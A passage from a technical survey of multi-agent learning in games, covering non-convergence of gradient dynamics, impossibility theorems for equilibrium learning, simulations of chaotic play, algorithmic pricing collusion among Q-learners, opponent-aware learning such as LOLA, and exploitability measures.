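Cai and colleagues note that these guarantees fail without concavity. One reason is that the payoff of an average strategy can differ greatly from the average payoff. In the chase game from the third section, where player 1 earns $(x-y)^2$ and player 2 loses it, suppose player 2 always chooses 1/2 and player 1 alternates between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns 1/4 every round, but would earn nothing by playing the average of its choices, 1/2. Averaging the weights of networks saved during training can fail for the same reason.

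With more players, or payoffs that don't sum to zero, vanishing regret guarantees only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which may consist entirely of strictly dominated strategies. In the fifth section's example, two drivers each earn 1 if they choose the same side of the road and 0 otherwise. Suppose each can also sound the horn all the way, which costs the driver 0.1 and changes nothing else. Honking is strictly dominated, because a driver always earns 0.1 more by staying silent. Suppose also that a coin decides whether both drive on the left or both on the right, and that they honk either way. Each earns 0.9. A driver who instead commits in advance to driving silently on one side matches the other only half the time and earns 0.5 on average, so this is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Under many learning rules the drivers would soon stop honking, but vanishing regret alone doesn't guarantee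 that.

### Circling an equilibrium

These guarantees apply to averages, not to the last iterate (the strategies in use at the end of learning). Suppose two players choose numbers $x$ and $y$, player 1 earns $xy$, and player 2 loses it. The equilibrium is $(0,0)$. If both take gradient steps of size 0.1 at the same time, then

$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,y_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,x_t.$$

Each step multiplies the squared distance from the equilibrium by 1.01, because $(x_t+0.1y_t)^2 + (y_t-0.1x_t)^2 = 1.01\,(x_t^2+y_t^2)$. After 100 steps, the distance has grown by a factor of $1.01^{50} \approx 1.645$. Players who start at $(1,0)$ go round the equilibrium about one and a half times and end near $(-1.41, 0.85)$. Their average position over those steps is only 0.26 from the equilibrium.

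Smaller steps slow the drift away from the equilibrium but don't reverse it. With steps of 0.01, the distance from the equilibrium grows by 5 percent in 1,000 steps. If the players take turns, they stay on a closed curve around the equilibrium without converging to it.

Optimistic updates correct the drift. Each player follows twice the current slope minus the previous one, which is a forecast of the next slope:

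$$x_{t+1} = x_t + 0.1\,(2y_t - y_{t-1}), \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t - 0.1\,(2x_t - x_{t-1}).$$

A player who responds to the opponent's current position is always slightly too late, and this delay pushes the pair away from the equilibrium. Optimistic steps bring them closer to it by responding to where the opponent is about to be. After 100 optimistic steps, the distance from the equilibrium has shrunk to about 0.61 of its initial value, and after 1,000 steps to less than 0.01. The extragradient method gives almost the same result by taking a trial step, measuring the slope there, and then using that slope for the real step.

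Regularisation subtracts a penalty for large strategies from each payoff. If the penalties are $0.1x^2$ and $0.1y^2$, the squared distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 3 percent per step, and after 100 steps the distance is 22 percent of its initial value. But a penalty usually moves the equilibrium. If player 1 earns $(x-1)(y-1)$ instead, the equilibrium is $(1,1)$ without the penalties but about $(0.77, 1.15)$ with them. Designers can reduce the penalty over time, or measure it from the players' recent strategies instead of from zero.

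*Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) reviews proofs that optimistic and extragradient methods converge in zero-sum games. It also cites proofs that play can diverge, repeat periodically or be chaotic even when its long-run averages are good. It reports a result from Flokas and colleagues on follow-the-regularised-leader rules, which choose the strategy that would have done best so far, after subtracting a penalty for extreme strategies. When players use these rules in effectively any finite game, an equilibrium in which some player randomises does not attract all nearby starting points, even though the rules have optimal regret guarantees.

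### A chase that ends in a corner

In the chase game, gradient learning converges, but to a bad outcome for player 1. Both players choose numbers between 0 and 1, starting at $(x,y) = (0.6, 0.5)$. The slope of each player's payoff in its own number is $2(x-y)$, which is 0.2 at the start. With steps of size 0.1, both numbers rise by 0.02, so the gap between them stays the same. After 20 steps, the players are at $(1, 0.9)$. Player 1 cannot go higher, and player 2 closes a fifth of the remaining gap with every step, so play converges to $(1,1)$.

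Player 1 earned 0.01 per round during the chase and earns nothing at the end. It could earn 1 by switching its number to 0, but it cannot tell this from the slope of its payoff. Its total regret grows by almost 1 per round, so its average regret does not go to zero under gradient learning in this game. Player 2's payoff is concave in its own number, and its average regret does go to zero.

Optimistic steps also lead to $(1,1)$, because the two players still have identical slopes and move together until player 1 reaches the edge.

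The corner is not stable either. If a small error moves player 1 to 0.99 while player 2 is at 1, player 1 gains by moving down, and player 2 follows. Both players then move to $(0,0)$, and player 1 earns 0.0001 per round on the way. With noisy gradients, the players could keep moving between the two corners.

### Loops that attract learners

In other games, learners settle into a loop even though a genuine equilibrium exists. Suppose player 1 earns $xy + h(x) - h(y)$ and player 2 loses it, with

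$$h(z) = 0.1\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}z^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}z^4 - \tfrac{2}{15}z^6\right).$$

The function $h$ is zero at $z = 0$ and negative everywhere else, so $(0,0)$ is a Nash equilibrium. If both players follow the slope in small steps, the term $xy$ moves them in circles. Averaged over a full turn, $h$ pushes them inwards at distances below about 1 from the equilibrium, outwards between about 1 and 1.4, and inwards beyond that. Players who start within about 1 of the equilibrium reach it, while those who start further away approach a loop at a distance of about 1.4 and circle there forever, although no point on the loop is even a first-order Nash equilibrium.

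Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2021), in *The Limits of Min-Max Optimization Algorithms*, call such sets spurious attractors and prove that many training methods can converge to them, including extragradient and optimistic methods with noisy gradients and shrinking steps. In the example above, large optimistic steps pull inwards strongly enough to remove the loop, but small ones do not.

Alistair Letcher's *On the Impossibility of Global Convergence in Multi-Loss Optimization* (2021) constructs a two-player game with only one point where each player's payoff has zero slope in that player's own strategy. At that point, both payoffs are at a local minimum in the player's own strategy, so any method designed to avoid such points cannot converge in this game. The paper leaves open whether the same happens in the high-dimensional games that machine-learning researchers care about, such as generative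 adversarial networks.

### Rules that use only a player's own payoffs

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, proved that no uncoupled update rule, however sophisticated, can avoid all these failures in every game. A rule is uncoupled if a player's updates do not depend on the other players' payoffs. The updates may depend in any way on the others' current strategies and the player's own payoff function, and need not be designed to improve the player's payoff.

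One of their two proofs uses three players in a circle, each with two actions. Each player wants to choose differently from the next. In the basic version, the only equilibrium is for everyone to choose each action half the time. Changing the size of one player's payoffs changes only the next player's equilibrium probabilities, because those probabilities must keep the first player indifferent between the two actions.

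1. Suppose an uncoupled rule converges to the equilibrium in every game of this kind, and consider a profile where player 1 chooses its first action with probability 0.51 and the others with probability 0.5.
2. This profile is the equilibrium of a slightly different game, in which only player 3's payoffs have changed. The rule must keep every player still at an equilibrium, so player 1 does not move in that game.
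3. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games. Because the rule is uncoupled, player 1 does not move in the basic game either.
4. Near the basic equilibrium, a small error in player 1's probability therefore has no direct effect on how player 1 moves. The same is true of the other two.
5. The matrix that describes the motion near the equilibrium therefore has zeros on its diagonal, so its eigenvalues add up to zero. For all small errors to die out at an exponential rate, every eigenvalue would need a negative real part, which is impossible if they sum to zero.

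The theorem shows that no uncoupled rule in the form of a smooth differential equation can both converge from every starting point to the unique equilibrium of every game in the family and make errors near that equilibrium shrink exponentially. This holds even if the family contains only the games whose payoffs are within a fixed distance of the basic game's, however small that distance is.

Networks that train independently on their own rewards normally use uncoupled rules. Chao and Etesami's adaptive algorithm, discussed in the fourth section, is not uncoupled, because each player uses the gradients of the other players' costs. Uncoupled rules can succeed in special families of games, such as two-player zero-sum games, where a player who knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's.

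Hart and Mas-Colell note that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria, in which a common signal may coordinate the players. They suggest, half seriously, a conservation law for coordination, under which the learning process must supply some if the equilibrium involves none.

### Rules that stop at every equilibrium

A different impossibility theorem applies even to players who know everyone's payoffs. *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2023) uses the following game, where each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

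| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Centre** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

Six pairs of pure strategies are equilibria: Top-Left, Top-Right, Centre-Right, Centre-Middle, Bottom-Middle and Bottom-Left. Each pair differs from the next in one player's action, and the last differs from the first in the same way. Because of ties, every mixture between neighbours is also an equilibrium, so the equilibria form a closed ring with six sides.

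Suppose a continuous, deterministic rule leaves every equilibrium where it is and steadily brings all other profiles closer to the ring. After enough time, it has moved every profile into a thin tube around the ring. The set of all profiles has no holes, so we can shrink the ring continuously through smaller loops to a single point. Applying the rule for long enough moves all these loops into the tube, so the ring can shrink to a point without leaving the tube. But a loop that goes once around a tube can't shrink to a point inside it, so no such rule exists.

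The rules that this theorem excludes have three properties:

- The next profile is a continuous function of the current one, with no randomness. The argument can extend to rules with memory under further assumptions.
- Every Nash equilibrium is a resting point.
- Some continuous measure of progress falls whenever play is not at an equilibrium, and is constant on each connected set of equilibria.

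Only games with ties of this kind have rings of equilibria, and almost all games have no such ties. Without them, the players can move directly towards one chosen equilibrium, or stay where they are if they start at another. Milionis and colleagues point out that this satisfies all three conditions, but the players must compute the chosen equilibrium before they start, and no efficient method for computing it is known.

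Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026), in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, add that heading for one equilibrium works even in games with ties if the third condition is relaxed to let the measure of progress vary along a connected set of equilibria. They argue that the real obstacle is the computation each step requires. If a fast program could give the direction of travel, one could search the line from the current profile in that direction for an equilibrium. They prove that this search takes only polynomial time, so such a program would make equilibria easy to compute, which would imply P = PPAD.

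Biggar and colleagues conjecture that the same is true of every rule that converges to Nash equilibria in all games. The hardness of computing equilibria does not directly imply this, because a rule whose steps are quick to compute might need exponentially many of them. They also show that a large class of standard proof techniques is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

The topological problem remains even if approximate equilibria are accepted. For payoffs between 0 and 1 and tolerances up to about 0.09, Milionis and colleagues find a set of games with positive volume in which no rule of this type converges to the approximate equilibria. This version makes the stronger assumption that every approximate equilibrium is a resting point.

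### First-order equilibria can form rings too

Since non-concave games may have no Nash equilibrium in fixed strategies, first-order equilibria might seem an easier target. Soleymani, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria*, found the same obstacle there. In their game, each player chooses three numbers between 0 and 1. Player 1 earns

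$$x_1x_2 - x_1x_3 + x_2x_3 - x_2 + \tfrac12\|x-y\|^2,$$

and player 2 loses it. Player 2 therefore wants to copy player 1, as in the chase game, and every first-order equilibrium has $x = y$. The common point must be either the centre of the cube or somewhere on a loop of six edges that runs through the corners 000, 100, 110, 111, 011 and 001.

Soleymani and colleagues prove that no continuous, deterministic rule can both keep all these points fixed and bring every starting point close to the full set within the same time limit. The theorem covers gradient steps, changing step sizes, momentum, and extragradient and optimistic methods, as long as any memory they use also settles into a single state. The result still holds if the payoffs change slightly, and for approximate first-order equilibria with small enough tolerances.

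The theorem rules out stability of the set as a whole, but leaves open whether each starting point eventually leads to some first-order equilibrium. Soleymani and colleagues illustrate the difference with projected gradient steps on the first four terms of the payoff alone. The centre and every point of the loop are resting points, but from some starting points arbitrarily close to the centre, the steps lead far away from the whole set.

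The theorem does not cover rules that make random or sudden jumps, head for one selected equilibrium, or keep moving along the loop instead of stopping. These behaviours are not necessarily defects in practice. A developer who wants one good pair of networks has no reason to require training to stop at every first-order equilibrium, especially since some are much worse for a player than others.

*From Nash Equilibria to Chain Recurrent Sets* (2018) uses a theorem by the mathematician Charles Conley to propose what learning approaches if it need not end in equilibrium. A point is chain recurrent if play can return to it with arbitrarily small nudges along the way. Conley proved that every continuous dynamic approaches the set of such points. In the chase game, gradient learning in continuous time approaches the line $x = y$. In the game with payoff $xy$, however, every profile lies on a circle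 around the equilibrium and is chain recurrent, so the concept rules out no profiles.

### Random search and its cost

Random rules avoid these topological obstacles, and some of these rules are uncoupled. Hart and Mas-Colell (2006), in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium*, show that players who experiment at random and remember the last two rounds can reach a pure equilibrium whenever one exists. Under one such rule, a player repeats their action if no player changed action between the last two rounds and their own action was a best response. Otherwise, they choose at random. Once all players have played an equilibrium twice in a row, nobody changes again.

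The rule finds an equilibrium by chance. With ten players and two actions each, there are 1,024 possible outcomes. If only one is an equilibrium, random play takes about a million rounds on average to reach it twice in a row. With twenty players, it takes about a trillion.

For mixed equilibria, Foster and Young proposed regret testing in 2006:

1. Each player draws a mixed strategy at random and uses it for a long block of rounds.
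2. During the block, it occasionally tries each of its actions.
3. If some action earned noticeably more than the mixed strategy did, the player draws a new mixed strategy at random. Otherwise it keeps the old one.

A player needs to see only its own payoffs and doesn't have to know it has an opponent. Foster and Young proved that, with suitable settings, two players are close to equilibrium most of the time. In 2007, Fabrizio Germano and Gábor Lugosi extended the result to almost all finite games with any number of players. They also showed that play converges if players gradually tighten their tests.

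These rules are random and make sudden jumps, so they do not contradict the impossibility theorems, but they are very slow. If an equilibrium requires 20 probabilities, and each must be drawn from a particular tenth of its range, a random draw succeeds on average once in $10^{20}$ attempts. At a billion blocks per second, this would take about 3,000 years, and a neural network has far more than 20 weights.

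Sergiu Hart and Yishay Mansour proved in 2010 that better search can't always avoid a long learning process. In the worst case, players who each know only their own payoffs need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the number of players to reach a Nash equilibrium. A player's payoff table has an entry for every combination of actions, which is more than a billion entries for 30 players with two actions each, and each round reveals only one action per player.

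More natural rules reach a pure equilibrium in many games that have one. *Game connectivity and adaptive dynamics in many-action games* (2026) considers players who sometimes keep their current action and sometimes switch to a best response. In games with a pure equilibrium, some sequence of best responses usually leads to one from almost any starting point, and because players sometimes keep their current action, play eventually follows such a sequence. The rule fails in only a tiny share of games that have many actions, a pure equilibrium and no tied payoffs. However, Melvin Dresher calculated in 1970 that about 37 percent of large games with random payoffs have no pure equilibrium.

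### Repeated games where almost any outcome can attract learners

When the same players meet repeatedly, there are often too many equilibria. The folk theorem states that, if players are patient enough, an equilibrium can produce nearly any feasible combination of average payoffs, as long as each player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) proves a similar result for learning agents.

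They study Q-learning, in which an agent keeps a table of estimates $Q(s,a)$ of the total payoff from taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and choosing the best-looking actions afterwards. Here the situation is what happened in the last few rounds. After receiving a reward $r$ and arriving in situation $s'$, the agent changes its estimate to

$$Q(s,a) + \gamma\,\bigl[r + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\bigr],$$

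where $\gamma$ is a small step size and $\delta$ is the weight of the next round relative to this one. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate and occasionally picks one at random.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma of the fifth section, with $\delta = 0.9$ and a memory of one round, two equilibria have these tables:

| What happened last round | Grim trigger: cooperate / defect | Always defect: cooperate / defect |
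|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 30 / 14 | 9 / 10 |
| Anything else | 9 / 10 | 9 / 10 |

The tables differ only in the first row. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that any departure from the best action lowers an agent's payoff, so small errors in the estimates don't change the agents' choices.

Askenazi-Golan and colleagues prove that each strict equilibrium of this kind has a neighbourhood of starting tables from which learning stays at the equilibrium. For any probability below 1, such as 99 percent, agents that start close enough and use small enough steps have that probability of never changing their preferred actions. If agents are patient enough and have enough memory, these strict equilibria come close to every feasible combination of payoffs that gives each player more than its minimum. This minimum is the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player with fixed actions,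 if the player knows those actions and best responds. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 1, so possible outcomes include average payoffs of 3 each, 2 each, or 4 for one player and 1.2 for the other.

The theorem does not apply to matching pennies. A player who knows the opponent's fixed action wins every time, so the minimum is 1 for both players, and they can't both earn more. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues note that Q-learners generally can't learn the mixed strategies that would hold an opponent to a lower payoff.

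They prove similar results for a family of policy-learning rules that includes gradient steps. These rules learn over many separate episodes, and when the policies converge to an equilibrium, the payoffs converge to the equilibrium payoffs. Q-learners explore while they play, so their long-run payoffs can differ greatly from those of the equilibrium in their tables. Suppose two agents have the grim-trigger table, and each picks a random action 1 percent of the time. An accidental defection occurs about once in 100 rounds. Both agents then defect until they both cooperate by accident in the same round, which takes about 40,000 rounds on average. As long as their tables stay the same, both agents prefer to cooperate after mutual cooperation, but they defect more than 99 percent of the time.

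When firms delegate pricing to learning programs, the possible outcomes include both competitive prices and high prices sustained by the threat of a price war, so knowing that the programs will converge is little help in predicting what they will charge. The proof also gives no minimum size for the neighbourhoods, so one outcome may attract nearly all the starting tables that developers use, while another attracts only tables deliberately set close to it.

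## Simulations of learning rules in small games and markets

Simulations can estimate how many starting points lead to each outcome, which the Q-learning theorem in the previous section leaves open. A researcher fixes a game and a learning rule, runs the rule from many starting points, and records whether play settles, where it settles, and how the results depend on the settings. The impossibility theorems show that broad classes of rules must fail in some games, and simulations help to show how common failure is.

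### Games with random payoffs

Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, drew the payoffs of two-player games at random and gave each player 50 actions. Both players used a form of experience-weighted attraction, a rule that economists have fitted to the behaviour of people in experiments. Each player keeps a score $Q_i$ for every action $i$ and updates all the scores in every round:

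$$Q_i \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i + u_i,$$

where $u_i$ is what action $i$ would earn on average against the opponent's current probabilities. The player then chooses action $i$ with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta Q_i}$. The number $\alpha$ is the rate of memory loss. At 0 all past rounds count equally, and at 1 only the latest round counts. The number $\beta$ controls how strongly a higher score raises an action's probability.

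If play settles, each score equals $u_i/\alpha$, so the probabilities are proportional to $e^{u_i/T}$ with $T = \alpha/\beta$. Economists call this resting point a quantal response equilibrium and call $T$ the exploration rate. The quantal response equilibrium is close to a Nash equilibrium only if $T$ is small. In the driving game of the previous section, sounding the horn always lowers the driver's payoff by 0.1. A driver who uses this rule still honks 12 percent of the time at $T = 0.05$, and 0.005 percent of the time at $T = 0.01$.

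Galla and Farmer varied the memory loss and the correlation between the two players' payoffs, from −1 (a zero-sum game) to 0 (unrelated payoffs). Sanders, Galla and Farmer (2016), in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players*, added positive correlations and games with up to five players. The typical results were as follows:

| Players' payoffs | High exploration rate | Low exploration rate |
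|---|---|---|
| Opposed | One resting point | Loops or chaos |
| Unrelated | One resting point | Loops or chaos |
| Aligned | One resting point | Several resting points |

When players have opposed or unrelated interests, play tends not to settle at the low exploration rates that would put a resting point close to a Nash equilibrium. Two-player games that are exactly zero-sum are an exception, because play settles in them at any positive rate of memory loss. With three or more players, even exactly zero-sum games can be chaotic.

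In a chaotic run, play never repeats, and a tiny change in the starting point eventually leads to very different behaviour. In some of Galla and Farmer's runs, the probability of an action fell as low as $10^{-72}$ for long periods and then rose until the player used the action often. The probabilities of many actions swung at once. Galla and Farmer argue that a careful player could predict a simple loop from similar moments in the past, but that no realistic amount of data would be enough to predict chaos with so many dimensions. They conjecture that some games are unlearnable by any method that relies on past play.

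The simulations are weak evidence for this conjecture, because both players always used the same rule. If one player switched to a fixed strategy, the other would face a problem that doesn't change, and its scores would settle. The chaos therefore depends on both players learning, as well as on the game.

### More players and more connections

Simulations with many players quickly become impractical. A game with ten players and ten actions each has $10^{11}$ payoffs, and in the five-player simulations Sanders and colleagues could give each player only four actions. They therefore also calculated where play stops settling when the number of actions is infinite. They scaled the payoffs so that, against opponents who choose completely at random, a player's actions have average payoffs with a standard deviation of 1. If the players' payoffs are unrelated, play settles only if

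$$T > \sqrt{e\,(n-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of players and $e \approx 2.718$. The threshold is 1.65 for two players, 3.3 for five and 16.5 for 101. At a rate of 1.65, a player is 1.8 times as likely to choose an action that earns 1 more than another. At 16.5, it is only 1.06 times as likely, so its choices are almost random.

In these games every player affects every other. In many real systems an agent deals with only a few neighbours, such as the robots within radio range. Hussain, Leonte and colleagues (2023), in *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning*, studied networks in which each linked pair plays a two-player game and each agent's payoff is the sum over its links. They proved that a continuous-time version of the same learning rule converges to a single resting point if every agent's exploration rate is above

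$$\tfrac12\,\delta \times (\text{largest number of neighbours}),$$

where $\delta$ measures how far the games are from zero-sum. Suppose each pair plays rock-paper-scissors, but a tie is worth 0.5 to one player and −0.3 to the other. Then $\delta$ is 0.2. In a ring, where everyone has two neighbours, a rate above 0.2 is enough for any number of agents. If 50 agents are all linked to each other, the theorem requires a rate above 4.9.

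Simulations show the same pattern. In Hussain and Belardinelli (2024), *Stability of Multi-Agent Learning in Competitive Networks*, 50 agents in a ring settled at a rate of about 0.3 in a game of this kind, while 50 fully connected agents needed a much higher rate. Leonte, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence and Connectivity*, drew the links at random. With a 5 percent chance of a link between each pair, rates below 2 were enough for learning to settle even with more than 150 agents. With a 75 percent chance, learning could fail to settle with as few as 25 agents. Each agent has about 7 neighbours in the larger group, compared with 18 in the smaller one.

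Part of this effect arises because payoffs are summed over neighbours. An agent with more neighbours has more at stake, so a given exploration rate makes its choices less random. In Hussain and Belardinelli's formula for the average case over random payoffs, the required rate grows with the square root of the number of neighbours, as does the spread of the summed payoffs. If the payoffs were scaled to keep that spread constant, the number of neighbours would make no difference. Stability also depends on how agents affect each other, as well as how many are connected. The games of Sanders and colleagues have a constant spread but still become less stable with more players. In those games, a payoff depends on the whole combination of actions, so a change by any one opponent can reorder all of a player's options.

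### Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Markets have far more structure than random games. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) let Q-learning programs set prices for competing firms over many rounds. The firms had constant costs per unit and faced logit demand, a standard model in which a lower price attracts more buyers but never all of them.

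Suppose two firms each have a unit cost of 1, and firm 1 sells to a share of buyers equal to

$$\frac{e^{4(2-p_1)}}{e^{4(2-p_1)} + e^{4(2-p_2)} + 1},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the prices and the 1 stands for buying nothing. In the equilibrium of a single round, both charge 1.47 and earn 0.223 per potential buyer. If they maximised their joint profit, both would charge 1.92 and earn 0.337. A convenient measure of collusion is the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the first of these profits and 100 percent at the second. If both charge 1.70, each earns 0.304, a profit gain of 71 percent.

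A price of 1.70 is not stable in a single round, because a firm that undercuts to 1.57 raises its profit by 0.017, to 0.321. In a repeated market, the threat of a price war can deter this, even if firms remember only the previous round's prices. Suppose each firm charges 1.70 if both charged the same price in the previous round, and 1.47 otherwise. Undercutting then gains a firm 0.017 once and costs it 0.081 in the next round, so it is unprofitable unless the firm values next-round profit at less than about a fifth of current profit.

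Calvano and colleagues found that their programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price, without communicating. After a price cut, the programs punished it for a limited time and then gradually returned to high prices. The result held when firms had different costs or demand, when the number of firms changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty.

Returning to high prices after a punishment matters when programs still experiment, because they sometimes cut prices by accident. The grim-trigger Q-learners of the previous section rarely cooperated, because only another accident could end a punishment. With the one-round punishment above, an accidental price cut leads to only one round of competitive prices.

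Later simulations replaced the table of estimates with a neural network. *By Fair Means or Foul* (2024) used two such methods, DQN and PPO. DQN is a form of Q-learning in which a network estimates the value of each action, while PPO adjusts a policy network directly and limits the size of each change. The paper reports that both can reach prices above the competitive level without being told to, so the result is not limited to methods that use tables.

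### Learned punishment or too little exploration

Economists disagree about why such programs charge high prices. One explanation is that they have learned strategies like the one above, in which each program keeps its price high because a cut would bring retaliation. The other is that they stopped exploring too early to learn that a lower price would earn more.

The second explanation can apply even to programs that have no memory of earlier rounds and so cannot punish anyone. Suppose two such Q-learners play the prisoner's dilemma of the fifth section and count only the current round's payoff. If each tried defection mainly while the other was also defecting, each may estimate that defecting earns 1 and cooperating earns 3, in which case both cooperate.

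If one of them now tries defecting alone, it earns 5. With a step size of 0.1, its estimate of the value of defecting rises only from 1 to 1.4, so it goes back to cooperating. The estimate would exceed 3 only after seven such trials. If exploration fades out before then, both cooperate permanently, although each could gain by defecting and neither would retaliate.

A forced price cut can help distinguish the two explanations. In the example without memory, one forced defection lowers the other player's estimate for cooperation from 3 to 2.7, so that player keeps cooperating. A program that has learned to punish would respond by cutting its own price. The punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed therefore count against the simplest version of the second explanation.

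However, programs that retaliate are not necessarily in equilibrium. The punishment may be too weak to make a price cut unprofitable, or a different price path may exploit it. A stricter test would freeze one program and search for a response that earns much more against it than the other program does.

Longer exploration should eventually remove high prices that rest on outdated estimates, but not necessarily those that rest on a credible threat. The type of learner may also matter. A table stores a separate estimate for each price, so a wrong estimate stays wrong until the program tries that price again. In a network, the estimates share weights, so trying one price also changes the estimates for others. This could correct outdated estimates sooner or spread errors to prices that the program had judged correctly. High prices alone do not show whether the DQN and PPO programs rely on outdated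 estimates or credible threats.

### Learners that anticipate each other's learning

None of the learners described so far accounts for its effect on what the others learn. In 2018, Foerster and colleagues introduced LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), in which a player anticipates the other's next update and accounts for its own influence on it.

Suppose two hunters choose between stag and hare. Catching a stag takes both hunters and is worth 4 to each. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities with which hunters 1 and 2 choose stag. Hunter 1's payoff is $4pq + 3(1-p)$, and its slope in $p$ is $4q - 3$. If both hunters start with the same probability and keep adjusting it in the direction that raises their own payoff, they end up hunting stag only if the starting probability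 is above 0.75.

An opponent-aware hunter expects the other to take a step of size $\eta$ along its own slope. It therefore adds a peer term to its slope:

$$\eta \times \frac{\partial u_1}{\partial q} \times \frac{\partial^2 u_2}{\partial p\,\partial q} = \eta \times 4p \times 4.$$

The first derivative is how much hunter 1 gains if hunter 2 chooses stag more often. The second is how much hunter 1's choice of stag makes stag more attractive to hunter 2. With $\eta = 0.05$, the term is $0.8p$, and the threshold falls from 0.75 to 0.625. The share of starting probability pairs that lead to stag rises from 12.5 to 28 percent.

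The peer term can also stop players from circling. In the previous section, two players with payoffs $xy$ and $-xy$ took steps of size 0.1, and their squared distance from equilibrium grew by 1 percent per step. If both add the peer term with $\eta = 0.1$, that squared distance shrinks by 1 percent per step. Because the term uses the other player's payoff, these learners are not uncoupled, so Hart and Mas-Colell's theorem does not apply to them. This also limits their use, since each player must know or estimate how its rival's payoff changes.

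Later versions of LOLA include SOS, which aims for stable learning; COLA, which aims to make the players' predictions of each other consistent; and POLA, which uses a different update step. Meta-MAPG, another method, looks several updates ahead and allows for the player's own future learning. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) tests whether Meta-MAPG changes which equilibrium learners reach.

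They ran a stag hunt from a grid of 441 starting points. Ordinary gradient learning reached cooperation from 27.0 percent of them, and Meta-MAPG from 42.6 percent. To find the cause, they switched parts of the method on and off in 100 runs of each game:

| Learning rule | Stag hunt: runs that cooperate | Repeated prisoner's dilemma: runs that cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gradient | 27% | 8% |
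| With own future learning only | 27% | 8% |
| With peer term only | 42% | 32% |
| With both (Meta-MAPG) | 42% | 37% |

The peer term accounts for the whole gain in the stag hunt and most of it in the prisoner's dilemma, where the remaining difference of 5 points is within the margin of error. Larger steps do not explain the gain in the stag hunt, since ordinary learning with steps of matching size succeeded from only 27.2 percent of starting points. But the size of the gain depends on the weight that the researchers chose for the correction. Raising this weight from 0 to 5 increased the share of successful starting points from 29.8 to 62.8 percent.

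Shcherbinin and colleagues also prove that if the term pulls towards a chosen equilibrium when play is near it, the term enlarges the region from which learning is guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. The term is generally not zero at an equilibrium, so keeping it can shift the point where learning stops. They therefore propose removing it once play is close enough. In the stag hunt, this made little difference. Cooperation occurred in 42.5 percent of runs when they removed the term and 41.25 percent when they kept it.

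In other games the peer term can lower both learners' payoffs. Suppose two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 2. If neither swerves, each gets −4. Driving straight teaches the other driver to swerve, so the peer term pushes both towards driving straight. Two ordinary learners that start with the same probability of driving straight both settle at a probability of 0.2 and earn 0.8 on average. With the peer term and $\eta = 0.05$, both settle at 1/3 and earn only 0.44.

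The evidence from neural networks is much weaker. Shcherbinin and colleagues trained 25 pairs of networks per method on a cooperative cooking game. The version with only the peer term had the highest average score, 4.77, compared with 3.10 for ordinary learning. But nearly all of the 4.77 came from one run that scored 117. The other 24 runs averaged about 0.1, and the median was zero for every method. When networks played a prisoner's dilemma, every method ended in defection.

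### Short runs and rare outcomes

A simulation may stop before play has settled. Sanders and colleagues saw runs that looked chaotic for a long time and then suddenly reached a resting point. Hussain and Belardinelli ran their random games for 75,000 rounds and counted a run as converged only if, among other conditions, no probability varied by more than 1 percent of its largest value over the last 10,000 rounds. They note that this test can misclassify slow convergence as a failure to converge. A researcher can also make the opposite mistake, because players who circle an equilibrium in small steps may drift outwards so slowly that their path looks like a stable loop.

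Simulations can also miss outcomes that few starting points lead to. Sanders and colleagues used 500 random starting points for each combination of settings. If one starting point in 1,000 leads to a different outcome, 500 random draws have a 61 percent chance of missing it. That outcome could still be the usual one in practice, because developers do not choose initial weights and training data the way a researcher draws starting points for a small game.

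## Tests of how exploitable trained game-playing agents are

The simulations in the previous section show whether learning settles and sometimes where it settles. In zero-sum games, researchers can also measure how far a trained agent is from equilibrium. They freeze the agent's strategy, look for the opponent that does best against it, and record how much that opponent wins.

### Computing exploitability

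Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define the exploitability of a pair of policies as

$$\tfrac12\left[\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1',\pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1,\pi_2')\right],$$

where $J$ is player 1's average payoff. This is what a best-responding opponent earns on average if it takes each player's seat half the time.

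The best reply to the first section's rock-heavy policy (half rock, and a quarter each of paper and scissors) is to always play paper, which earns $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac14(0)+\tfrac14(-1) = \tfrac14$. If both players use this policy, $J$ becomes 1/4 when only player 1 switches to paper and −1/4 when only player 2 does, so the exploitability is $\tfrac12(\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = \tfrac14$.

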